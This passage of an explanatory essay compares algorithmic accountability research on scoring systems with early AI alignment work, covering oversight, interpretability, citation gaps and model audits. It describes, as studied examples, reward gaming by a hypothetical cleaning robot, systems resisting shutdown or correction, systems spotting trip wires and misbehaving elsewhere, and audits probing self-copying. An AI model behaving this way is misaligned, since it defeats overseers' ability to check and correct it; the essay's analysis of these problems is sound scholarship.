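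Two agencies could classify the same tool differently. PATTERN, like COMPAS, estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. In the 2025 inventory, the Office of Justice Programs listed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. A prisoner who looked only at the Bureau's entry would find no answers about monitoring or appeals.

Agencies also replaced earlier answers without explanation. The Department of Homeland Security conceded that an inaccurate score from its Hurricane Score tool might lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. In 2024 the department said that people could contest an outcome through an established process, but in 2025 it said that the law precluded an appeal. It also removed country of origin from its list of the personal characteristics the tool used. Nothing in the 2025 edition showed that either answer had changed.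 The department retired the tool in July 2026.

Some of the gaps were temporary. Agencies left the question about possible harms blank for 102 of the high-impact systems in use (45 percent), and 94 of those systems belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs. After a deadline in April 2026, the department completed its risk-management answers for most of its systems and moved the rest into categories that did not require them. The consolidated public file did not distinguish late answers from answers that were no longer required.

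The 2024 edition had also measured the problem that Brauneis and Goodman encountered, with a question on whether documents such as performance figures and a statement of intended use were available for each system. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17 percent of entries, and the 2025 edition dropped the question.

Das, Vashistha and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a log of every change to the questions and answers, and a stated reason whenever an agency moves a system into or out of a high-impact category. These changes would make the inventory easier to follow from year to year, but they would not show whether the answers were true, since agencies would still be describing their own systems.

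So far, registers may have done more good inside government than outside it. Dutch oversight bodies and watchdog groups told a researcher that the entries were of limited use to them, and only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. But according to Peljto and colleagues' review, the same research found that filling in an entry made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Many of the American agencies that received the 42 requests had no record of asking such questions.

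## What alignment research said about opacity and oversight in the same years

The scholars who studied scoring systems wanted power over the people who ran them. Alignment research, which tries to make capable AI systems pursue what people intend and remain correctable, dealt mainly with how the systems themselves behaved. Its researchers also wrote about oversight, verification and control from 2015 to 2017, but they usually used these words differently.

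### The research priorities of 2015

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed research that they thought would help to keep AI reliable and useful to society. The article first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, after a conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter that drew on it. It divided the technical work into four problems:

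- Verification: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity: how to make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not also do harm ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating it.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful control once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

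Verification and validity are separate problems because a proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, the behaviour satisfies ψ". A correct proof can still protect nobody if the assumption φ is false in the real world or the requirement ψ is a bad description of what people want. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose goal is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. A programmer who coded the three-month limit on food stamps without its exceptions could likewise prove that the program enforced the limit in every case.

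The long-term part of the article discusses a control problem that does not come up in any of the six cases. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would keep it from completing the task. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not behave this way. FICO does not have this problem with its credit scores, since it can replace a formula whenever it likes.

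In a separate part on law and ethics, Russell and colleagues wanted a legal framework for accidents with self-driving cars. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, they wrote, the makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They also asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and how the right to privacy should apply to systems that interpret phone calls and surveillance footage. They wrote that policymakers should consider, among other things, whether anyone could verify compliance with a policy.

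The article does not mention scoring systems, due process, audits or how a person could dispute a prediction about herself. Its economics section comes closest, suggesting that AI could disrupt finance and insurance by predicting how people behave, and that the income gaps automation creates may follow lines of race, class and gender. A research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), interpreted the law and ethics questions as problems of "multistakeholder delegation", which arise when an AI system serves several people with different interests. A lender and its applicants would fit that description, but the 2015 examples did not include them.

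Russell and colleagues thought that nobody could yet write a goal for a machine that covered a whole body of law. They thought even a literal version would work badly, because legislators expect people to interpret laws flexibly, case by case. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, made a very similar point about programmers' specifications, but left the gaps for courts to settle. Russell and colleagues suggested instead that a machine might learn what people value by observing how they behave.

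### Scalable oversight and the cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for safety problems that researchers could already study by experiment. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought discussions of superintelligence were often needlessly speculative and wrote instead about accidents, in which a designer has one objective in mind but the finished system does something harmful and unexpected.

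"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. It may experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or use harsh chemicals in the office because they worked well on a factory floor.

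The problem most relevant to accountability is scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system when checking each of its actions is too expensive or too hard. The designers of an office-cleaning robot, for example, care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training attempt, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

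Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times in training and a thorough inspection takes two hours. Inspecting every attempt would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, so the designers inspect only 20. No dirt is visible after 15 of these cleanings, but in three of the 15 the inspector finds a mess under the rug. A robot trained only on visible dirt would get full reward for hiding the mess. If its training also includes the inspections, it can learn that a floor that looks clean satisfies the inspector only 80 percent of the time, and look for more reliable signs that the office is clean.

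Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error but receives its score on only a small share of its attempts. In one version, it can request the score when it predicts that doing so will help it learn the most. They suggested starting with simple balancing tasks, with the reward shown in a random 10 percent of episodes, then moving on to Atari games, where the system would have to learn on its own that the number on the screen tracks the real score.

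They also considered giving the system aggregate information about its decisions instead of marking each one. An audit like ProPublica's produces that kind of information, although the reporters published theirs to pressure officials, not to train COMPAS.

The inspector in the robot example is limited by time, not secrecy. She may look in every corner of the office and read all the code. Houston's teachers, by contrast, had a strong motive to check their scores but could not get the code or the data.

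Near its end, the paper lists fairness and transparency among several related problems, along with privacy, security, abuse and policy. It poses one question for each. The fairness question is how to make sure that machine learning systems don't discriminate, and the transparency question is how people can understand what complicated systems are doing. Amodei and colleagues called research on these topics urgent and expected it to overlap fruitfully with their own.

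Their references show how they understood "fairness" and "transparency". The six works on fairness include *Hiring by Algorithm*, about predicting and preventing disparate impact, so they knew at least some of the research on the problem that concerned Barocas and Selbst. All four works on transparency are about visualising what neural networks have learned, and none is about a person's right to see how an organisation judged her.

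*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real cases to find what such frameworks did not adequately address. One gap is that they define an accident by what the designer wanted. Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment and supervision, but Wisconsin's judges used it in sentencing. If a score misled a judge, the cause may have been the court's use of the software, even if the software worked as Northpointe intended.

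### What "interpretability" meant

Interpretability research studies how a trained model produces its outputs. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. He thought people wanted interpretability when a model's formal objective, usually accuracy on test data, did not match what they needed from it. For example, an employer wants hiring software to be ethical and legal as well as accurate, but cannot easily turn ethics into a number for the software to maximise.

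In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016), Zachary Lipton separated transparency, which is about how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which give useful information about a model's results without necessarily revealing how it reached them. A model can be transparent in several ways. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, each part may have an intuitive meaning, or it may be possible to prove that the training method will settle on a single answer.

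The invented lender's rule, with its three numbers, is transparent in all of these ways. According to Lipton, FICO also trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. But nobody could keep a formula with hundreds of variables in mind, and a small neural network might be easier to work through. He therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks.

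Even a single weight can be misleading. Lipton pointed out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on which other features a model includes. Suppose 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people have had the vaccine. Among the old, 16 of the 80 vaccinated people and 6 of the 20 others catch flu. Among the young, 1 of the 20 vaccinated people and 8 of the 80 others catch it. Vaccinated people catch flu less often in both age groups, but overall 17 percent of them catch it, compared with 14 percent of unvaccinated people. A model that leaves out age would give vaccination a weight that makes it look harmful.

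Lipton also warned that post-hoc explanations can be plausible but false, especially if developers design them to satisfy people. He compared them to the reasons given by college admissions officers who cite "leadership" when the real reason is race. He thought an explanation would be useful under the new European rules only if it made claims that someone could prove wrong, and if proving them wrong could change the decision. He found that little published research on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions, which was the main reason Citron and the Houston teachers wanted explanations.

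Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, agreed that the field relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three kinds of test:

| Test | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of a model's explanations |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output |
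| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program measures a stand-in for clarity, such as how few features the model uses |

The tests with no human participants are the cheapest, but they are of little use unless other experiments have shown that people understand models with fewer features. In another human-grounded test, volunteers say what change in the input would produce a desired output. A lender could use this test to check whether borrowers learn what they need to know from its refusal notices.

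Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations when they cannot fully specify a problem, such as when nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail or every way a loan model might discriminate. They distinguished such incompleteness from uncertainty, which statisticians can measure. They listed ad servers among the systems that do not need explanations, either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because people have tested the systems well enough to trust them. The AdFisher experiments on job ads give good reason to doubt that example.

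*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) looked back at these two papers and noted that researchers had since found technical faults in several popular methods and fixed many of them. It recommended stricter scientific practice to catch such faults earlier.

### Drawing what a neuron responds to

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) studied neurons inside GoogLeNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Each neuron is a small calculation that gives a high output for some patterns in an image. To find those patterns, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a neuron's output.

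Imagine a neuron that looks at three pixels in a row and computes

−*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ − *p*₃

where each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If all three start at a grey 0.5, the output is 0. The output rises when the outer pixels get darker and the middle one gets brighter, and the middle pixel counts twice as much. If each step lowers the outer pixels by 0.1 and raises the middle one by 0.2 until it reaches its limit, the row becomes black, white, black after five steps and the output is 2. The neuron evidently responds to a bright spot between dark ones.

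Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations in the same year, using almost the same kind of search. The main difference is that their search started from a real person's data and looked for the smallest useful change rather than the strongest response. Both kinds of search can produce unrealistic inputs. On GoogLeNet, an unrestricted search produces images full of meaningless high-frequency patterns. Olah and colleagues suppressed these patterns partly by shifting, rotating and resizing the image slightly before each step.

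According to Google Research's announcement of *Feature Visualization* (2017), the resulting pictures suggest that the network builds up its understanding in stages, detecting edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. But a single picture can mislead. One neuron seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads until the researchers generated more varied examples and found that it mostly responded to fur. Another responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, and they did not expect visualisation alone to give a satisfactory understanding.

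None of these three works on interpretability was presented as alignment research. Lipton cited Chouldechova on the prediction of reoffending and Goodman and Flaxman on the right to explanation, but not *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited both Goodman and Flaxman and *Concrete Problems*, and thanked Solon Barocas for his comments. *Feature Visualization* had the closest personal ties to alignment research, since Olah had helped write *Concrete Problems* and the acknowledgements thank Dario Amodei. But it built on DeepDream, earlier Google work on visualising neural networks, and made no argument about safety.

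### Four words with two sets of meanings

The next table compares what four words meant in the two bodies of work. The alignment row for opacity is based on interpretability research, because neither the 2015 priorities nor *Concrete Problems* used the word.

| Word | Body of work | Who watches | What they watch | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Accountability | People with scores, regulators, reporters | A decision and the organisation behind it | An error or bias stays hidden |
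| Opacity | Alignment | Researchers and developers | The inside of a trained model | The model has learned something its builders did not intend |
| Oversight | Accountability | Courts and public agencies | Decisions, mostly after the operator has made them | The operator breaks its rules and leaves no evidence |
| Oversight | Alignment | Someone who rates the system's work | Its behaviour, mostly in training | The system learns to do well on cheap signals |
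| Verification | Accountability | The public and oversight bodies | Whether one rule decided every case | An official makes an exception for someone |
| Verification | Alignment | The designer | Whether the system meets a formal requirement | The assumptions are false or the requirement is wrong |
| Control | Accountability | Courts and regulators | The operator | The operator refuses to change the software, or cannot |
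| Control | Alignment | The system's operators and users | The running system | The system resists correction |

Researchers in both fields worried about gaming and cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In *Accountable Algorithms*, the gaming comes from people outside the system, such as taxpayers who learn which entries on a tax return attract an audit. Lipton gives a similar example of borrowers who request higher credit limits to improve their debt ratios. In *Concrete Problems*, the system itself does the gaming. A cleaning robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses may pour bleach down the drain.

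Both fields faced the problem that a system might recognise a test and evade it. Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", deliberate vulnerabilities that a well-behaved system would leave alone, but conceded that a very capable system might recognise them and misbehave elsewhere. Cars had already evaded emissions tests by detecting them, but engineers had programmed the cars to do so, and a court could therefore hold someone responsible for the deception.

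The two bodies of work relied on similar evidence about verification. Russell and colleagues cited the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core program that manages a computer's hardware and other software. The kernel's developers wrote in *seL4* that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code are correct. Kroll and colleagues wrote that researchers had verified "entire operating systems", without naming one in the text. Amodei and colleagues instead cited the verification of the US aircraft collision avoidance system, and added that formal verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

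Russell and colleagues explained part of the difficulty with learned systems, which is that the known mathematical guarantees require impractically large amounts of data. In a simple case, suppose a program can learn any of *N* rules and finds one that fits all *n* of its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule will be wrong on no more than a share ε of new cases from the same source, provided that

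*n* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε

The network that predicted law students' grades had 941 weights. If a classifier of that size stores each weight in 32 bits, it has 2³⁰¹¹² possible rules. It would need about 2.1 million examples to guarantee a 99 percent chance that its error rate is at most 1 percent. The guarantee also fails if the new cases come from a different source than the examples, which was one of the Wisconsin court's worries about COMPAS.

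The two meanings of control were most similar for machines that people already supervised. Russell and colleagues discussed whether a human should be "in the loop" or "on the loop" of a vehicle or weapon, a distinction that Citron and Pasquale borrowed from the military and applied to credit scores. The two meanings differed most for future systems, because a regulator's order to switch off a machine is useful only if the operator can carry it out.

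## Why the two bodies of work stayed apart

Accountability scholars and alignment researchers seldom read each other's work, and their references are the most direct evidence of this. As a result, the two groups could use the same words with different meanings for years.

### Who cited whom

The table compares two works from each side.

| Work | What its authors could have cited from the other side | What they cited instead |
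|---|---|---|
| *The Scored Society* (2014) | Early essays on the dangers of advanced AI | Marvin Minsky on programs that improve themselves; a report on autonomous weapons |
| The 2015 research priorities | *Technological Due Process*, *The Scored Society* | Legal work on robots, self-driving cars and weapons |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) | The same two articles, and *Big Data's Disparate Impact* | Six works on fairness in machine learning |
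| *Accountable Algorithms* (draft of November 2016) | Both alignment papers | A textbook by one of the alignment researchers |

None of the four cites a work from the other pair. *The Scored Society* appeared before both alignment papers, so it could not have cited them, but it came closest to their subject. Citron and Pasquale wrote it for a law review's symposium on artificial intelligence. They quoted a passage in which Minsky said that a self-improving program would need "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process". They also cited Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who argued in 1976 that people should not hand over to computers "tasks that demand wisdom".

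The two bodies of work stayed apart even though they shared some sources and examples. Citron and Pasquale thanked Ryan Calo, a law professor who writes about robots, for including them in the symposium, and the 2015 priorities cite his work. Both papers also cite the 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch argued against fully autonomous weapons. A footnote in Kroll and colleagues' paper shows that the verified operating system they had in mind was seL4, which the 2015 priorities had also cited. On the use of randomness in AI, Kroll and colleagues cited a standard textbook by Peter Norvig and Stuart Russell, who was first author on the 2015 priorities. They explained randomness with a robot vacuum cleaner, which moves partly at random so that it does not get stuck under a table, and two of the other three works also mention a cleaning robot.

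Both sides also wrote about the same technical problem without noticing the overlap. If a system always acts on its best guess, it may never collect the data that would show the guess is wrong. Kroll and colleagues suggested that hiring software should sometimes pick candidates it predicts will do badly, and track how they perform. Suppose the invented lender refuses 1,000 people whose estimated chance of default is 40 percent, then gives loans to 20 of them at random. If the estimate is right, about eight should default. If only three do, the estimate is probably too high, because three or fewer defaults would happen less than 2 percent of the time if the true chance were 40 percent.

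Amodei and colleagues treated the same kind of experimenting as a hazard, as in their example of the robot and its wet mop. The lender's experiment is also risky, because the lender may lose money and a borrower who defaults is worse off than one who never got the loan. Each side addressed half of the problem, and an author who knew both literatures could have asked how many such loans a lender should make.

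Four works are a small sample, and a few interpretability researchers did read both literatures.

### Two counts of later papers

Larger counts exist only for later years. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship from 2020 to 2025. They use "ethics" for research on fairness, accountability and transparency, including work by the successors of the accountability scholars, and "safety" for a field that includes alignment.

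One study collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning and language processing. It kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model classified as relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. About 45 percent of the papers had only safety keywords, 46 percent had only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent had both.

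Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links between the remaining 4,564 people, 83.1 percent joined two members of the same camp. If the authors in two camps of equal size had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

The 83.1 percent figure probably overstates authors' preference for their own camp, because each author's label is based on their papers, and co-authors share papers. If two people have written two papers each, one of them together, half of each person's score comes from the same paper, so they will often get the same label even if neither cares about camps. The researchers tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this does not remove the effect, because shuffling gives co-authors unrelated labels.

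The camps are also less distinct than the headline figure suggests. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had written both safety and ethics papers. Someone who wrote only safety papers cannot have collaborated with someone who wrote only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have given at least one of them a mixed record. Every coauthorship between the camps therefore involves someone with a mixed record, and the measured size of the divide depends on how the calculation assigns these people to camps.

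Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the underlying figures are about authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, as happens in most sciences, and is not evidence of a special shortage of people linking the two fields.

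Their other main measurement found a smaller gap. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are assigned at random. The fields were somewhat further apart than expected by chance, but still connected.

Roytburg and Miller's study leaves out journals, technical reports and preprints, and researchers can read each other's work without writing together. It also cannot show what kept the fields apart between 2014 and 2017, because it covers only 2020 onward and measures the separation rather than its causes. Roytburg and Miller suggest that disagreements over priorities and methods explain the divide, but they did not test this.

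Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what AI ethics and AI safety papers said about each other's field. Their 1,775 ethics papers were the complete proceedings since 2018 of two conferences, one of them FAccT. Safety research has no equivalent conference and often appears as preprints, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model rated how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

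| Relation to the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% |
| Coexistence, with polite mentions but separate work | 72 papers |
| Bridging, with an attempt to work on shared problems | 59 papers |
| Confrontation, with an attempt to discredit the other side | 32 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper can be put in that category simply because it never mentions the other field. Someone who proves a theorem about fair classifiers, for example, may have no reason to bring up AI systems that resist being switched off. The low rate of open hostility, under 1 percent of the papers, is more informative. Hostility was more common in ethics papers, while safety papers were more likely to coexist with the other field or to bridge the two.

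The two fields shared many concerns, including opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce, and weak governance. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harms that had already happened, while safety papers dealt more with risks that future capabilities might bring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left the institutional reasons for the divide to sociologists and anthropologists, who would have to study the people involved.

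### Scores and agents

Credit scores and capable agents are very different systems. A credit score comes from a formula that a clerk could follow on paper, so nobody who studied credit scores needed a theory of machines that resist correction, and researchers designing such a theory had little to learn from credit scores.

This partly explains the separation, but the subjects overlapped more than the examples suggest. Citron and Pasquale expected scoring systems to change by themselves. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission's experts to be able to assess systems "whose predictions change pursuant to AI logic" and to look for bias that emerged as a system evolved. *Concrete Problems* focused on problems that researchers could already study by experiment.

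The years since 2020 are a better test, because both fields have worked on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. If they had stayed apart only because they studied different machines, the separation should have faded, but Roytburg and Miller still found some in 2025. However, there is no comparable count from before 2020, so the gap may once have been much wider.

### The firm or the model

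The two sides also worried about different sources of harm. Kroll and colleagues imagined a corrupt tax authority that decides whom it wants to audit, guesses what will be on those people's returns, and writes a rule to catch them. The rule doesn't have to name anyone, because a postcode, a gender and a birth month can be enough to identify a person. They proposed making the authority publish a commitment to its rule before the returns come in. In *Concrete Problems*, the designer is honest, and the harm comes from what the system has learned to do.

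The best explanation for why the two sides developed different methods is that they distrusted different things and so needed different evidence. A developer who distrusts her own model can inspect it, retrain it and trust her own test results, but a borrower who distrusts a lender cannot rely on the lender's tests, however good they are. A better method for looking inside a neural network would therefore have done little for Houston's teachers, who could not get the code. Nor could an alignment researcher tell whether a rule was safe from proof that a company had applied it to everyone.

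Differences over what causes harm do not explain why the two groups of researchers ignored each other, because neither group blamed only one kind of cause. Kroll and colleagues described three ways in which machine learning can discriminate. Only one, which they called masking, involves intent to discriminate. They also described a radiation machine whose software had a subtle bug. It gave patients unsafe doses in six accidents, and three people died. The investigators blamed overconfident engineers and operators, who did not recognise the problem even after several accidents. The case fits the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems*.

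### Law or training

Another explanation, that lawyers try to constrain companies while alignment researchers try to train better models, is only partly right. It fits Citron and the Houston teachers well, but not the computer scientists on the accountability side. Kroll and colleagues devoted several pages to ways of making a model fairer while it learns.

One of these methods is to add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

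cost = prediction error + λ × unfairness

The number λ sets how much fairness counts in training, which minimises the error plus λ times the gap between two groups' approval rates. Suppose one version of a model has an error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20, while another has an error of 0.12 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0, training selects the first version. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 0.20 and 0.145, so it selects the second. An alignment researcher who penalises a robot for breaking vases uses the same technique with a different penalty.

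Another method came from Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and three other computer scientists, who proposed in 2012 that a system should treat similar people similarly. In a simple version, the rule is

|*P*(*a*) − *P*(*b*)| ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*)

where *P* is each person's chance of getting a loan and *d* measures how different the two people are for that purpose. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has an 80 percent chance, the other must have at least 75 percent.

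Hiding a person's race or culture from the software can defeat this aim. Kroll and colleagues gave the example of a social network that looks for fake profiles. In European cultures many people share the same names, so a unique name is a sign of a fake profile. In some Native American cultures unique names are normal, so the software would flag real people as fake unless it took their culture into account.

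Someone still has to choose *d*, and the two sides disagreed about how. Kroll and colleagues left such questions largely to the courts, while Russell and colleagues hoped that a machine could learn people's values. A lawyer could fairly object that the second approach gives the machine the court's role. An alignment researcher could reply that a court's judgement may come too late if the system can prevent anyone from changing it.

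The split between law and training was not clean on the other side either, given the legal questions in the 2015 priorities.

### Disciplines, meetings and money

The accountability scholars published many of their main works in law reviews, which few machine learning researchers read, and few lawyers read the preprints and conference papers that alignment researchers published. Vocabulary was also an obstacle. Kroll and colleagues had to explain in a footnote that "discrimination" is a neutral word in computer science, where a program may discriminate between faces and inanimate objects.

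But that footnote also shows that people could cross disciplinary boundaries when they wanted to. Computer scientists and lawyers wrote *Accountable Algorithms* together, which must have been harder than reading a paper by other computer scientists. The fairness researchers also held their first workshop at NIPS, so for them at least, a difference in discipline doesn't explain the distance from alignment research.

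Separate meetings and funders probably mattered more. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the open letter on the 2015 priorities, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Microsoft helped pay for New York University's conferences on algorithms. Researchers with different funders and audiences do not need each other's approval. Roytburg and Miller also report that effective altruism heavily influenced safety research. Many members of this movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, give high priority to preventing human extinction.

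There is still little evidence that funding caused the separation. Showing that funders kept the two groups apart would require comparing who applied for which grants and who reviewed the applications. The few researchers who did cross over suggest that contact through collaborators mattered. Finale Doshi-Velez cited both sides in her 2017 paper with Been Kim, and in the same year she was working with Harvard lawyers on the right to explanation. Her collaborators had introduced her to the other side's questions, and most researchers in either group had no similar opportunity.

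### Which harms come first

People in both fields have explained the divide mostly in terms of priorities. The ethics side's complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument", is that spending limited money, talent and attention on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from people whom AI is already harming. Kate Crawford made an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in *The New York Times* in June 2016, the same month as *Concrete Problems*. She wrote that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men, while people who already faced bias were living with present threats from AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru later went further in a *Wired* essay titled *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*.

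Alignment researchers make what is called the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into instructions for an engineer. They also work on harms that have not happened yet, because if a system could stop people from correcting it, the problem would have to be solved beforehand. By contrast, a state can repay people whom its software has wrongly accused of fraud, as long as someone can still correct the software.

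The argument that concern about superintelligence distracted from existing harms is stronger as a claim about attention than as a claim about research. By 2016, Colorado's benefits system and Michigan's fraud software had harmed thousands of people, but few newspapers covered them as eagerly as they covered superintelligence. However, a mathematician who works on corrigibility would not necessarily have worked on Medicaid notices otherwise, and nobody has measured how much effort one field took from the other.

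The scoping argument was already too broad in 2016. The fairness penalty and the rule that similar people be treated similarly are exact enough to program, and zero-knowledge proofs are exact by nature. The argument applies better to proposals such as a fair hearing, but providing a hearing is an agency's responsibility rather than an engineer's.

The timing also makes a quarrel over priorities a poor explanation for the separation, since Amodei and colleagues had welcomed research on fairness in 2016. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that the relationship has become more contentious over the past few years, by which time each side had its own meetings and funders. The quarrel probably reinforced a separation that already existed. The two sides suspected different causes of harm, which left them less to borrow from each other, and they tended to miss even that because they met in different places.

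### What an auditor of an AI model may see

Some early attempts addressed both sets of problems together. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute published the Asilomar principles, which many alignment researchers signed. Under one of them, any autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. That principle would have supported Loomis's argument in the Wisconsin case decided six months earlier. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) listed outside audits, audit trails and interpretability research together as ways for developers to support their claims.

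Audits of the leading AI models then made it hard to separate suspicion of the model from suspicion of the company, because an auditor has to ask both whether the model may do something dangerous and whether the company is telling the truth about it. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could gain resources and copy itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the testers could not train the model further and did not have the final version.

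Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explained why such limits matter in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Max Tegmark, one of the authors of the 2015 priorities, was also an author of this paper, and the team presented it at FAccT, the conference that grew out of the fairness workshops. They distinguished three kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs.
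- With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and can train it further.
- With "outside-the-box" access, the auditor sees how the company built the model, including its data, documents and internal test results.

White-box access saves an auditor much work. Suppose a model turns 1,000 numbers into a score, and she wants to know which of them affect the score most. Without the model's weights, she needs one query for the original case and another for each number she changes, or 1,001 in all. If she has the weights, one forward pass and one backward pass give her the sensitivity of the score to all 1,000 numbers. She can also use these sensitivities to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, much as Wachter and colleagues searched for counterfactuals.

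Further training can test whether a model that refuses a dangerous request has the ability to carry it out. The model may lack the ability, or the company may only have trained it to refuse. If a little extra training makes it comply, it had the ability all along, and a thief who stole the weights could use it.

Kroll and colleagues had ranked black-box testing last for a similar reason. Their article also helps with the problem of the missing final version, which resembles their example of uncertified software on voting machines. A company could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model before an audit begins, and the auditor could confirm that the file she tested matches it. Customers who use the model over the internet cannot see the file, so they would need further proof that their answers came from the same model. Such proofs are still very slow for the largest models.

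Companies object that an auditor given the weights might leak them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggested that auditors could work on the company's premises, or send their tests to the model through a controlled connection, under contracts like those that bind financial auditors. This is close to what Pasquale called qualified transparency, and it has the same weakness, which is that the public has to trust the auditor.

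The arrangement is about to become common in the United States. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have made voluntary commitments to set up internal safety teams and to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who might check them.

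Few employers have published an audit under New York's law on hiring software, which shows how much the details of an audit requirement matter. An AI company that chooses and pays its auditor, and decides what the auditor may examine, could meet its commitment to an audit with a black-box test of an early version of its model. To satisfy both an alignment researcher and an accountability scholar, the company would have to let the auditor examine the internals of the model it sells and publish the findings.
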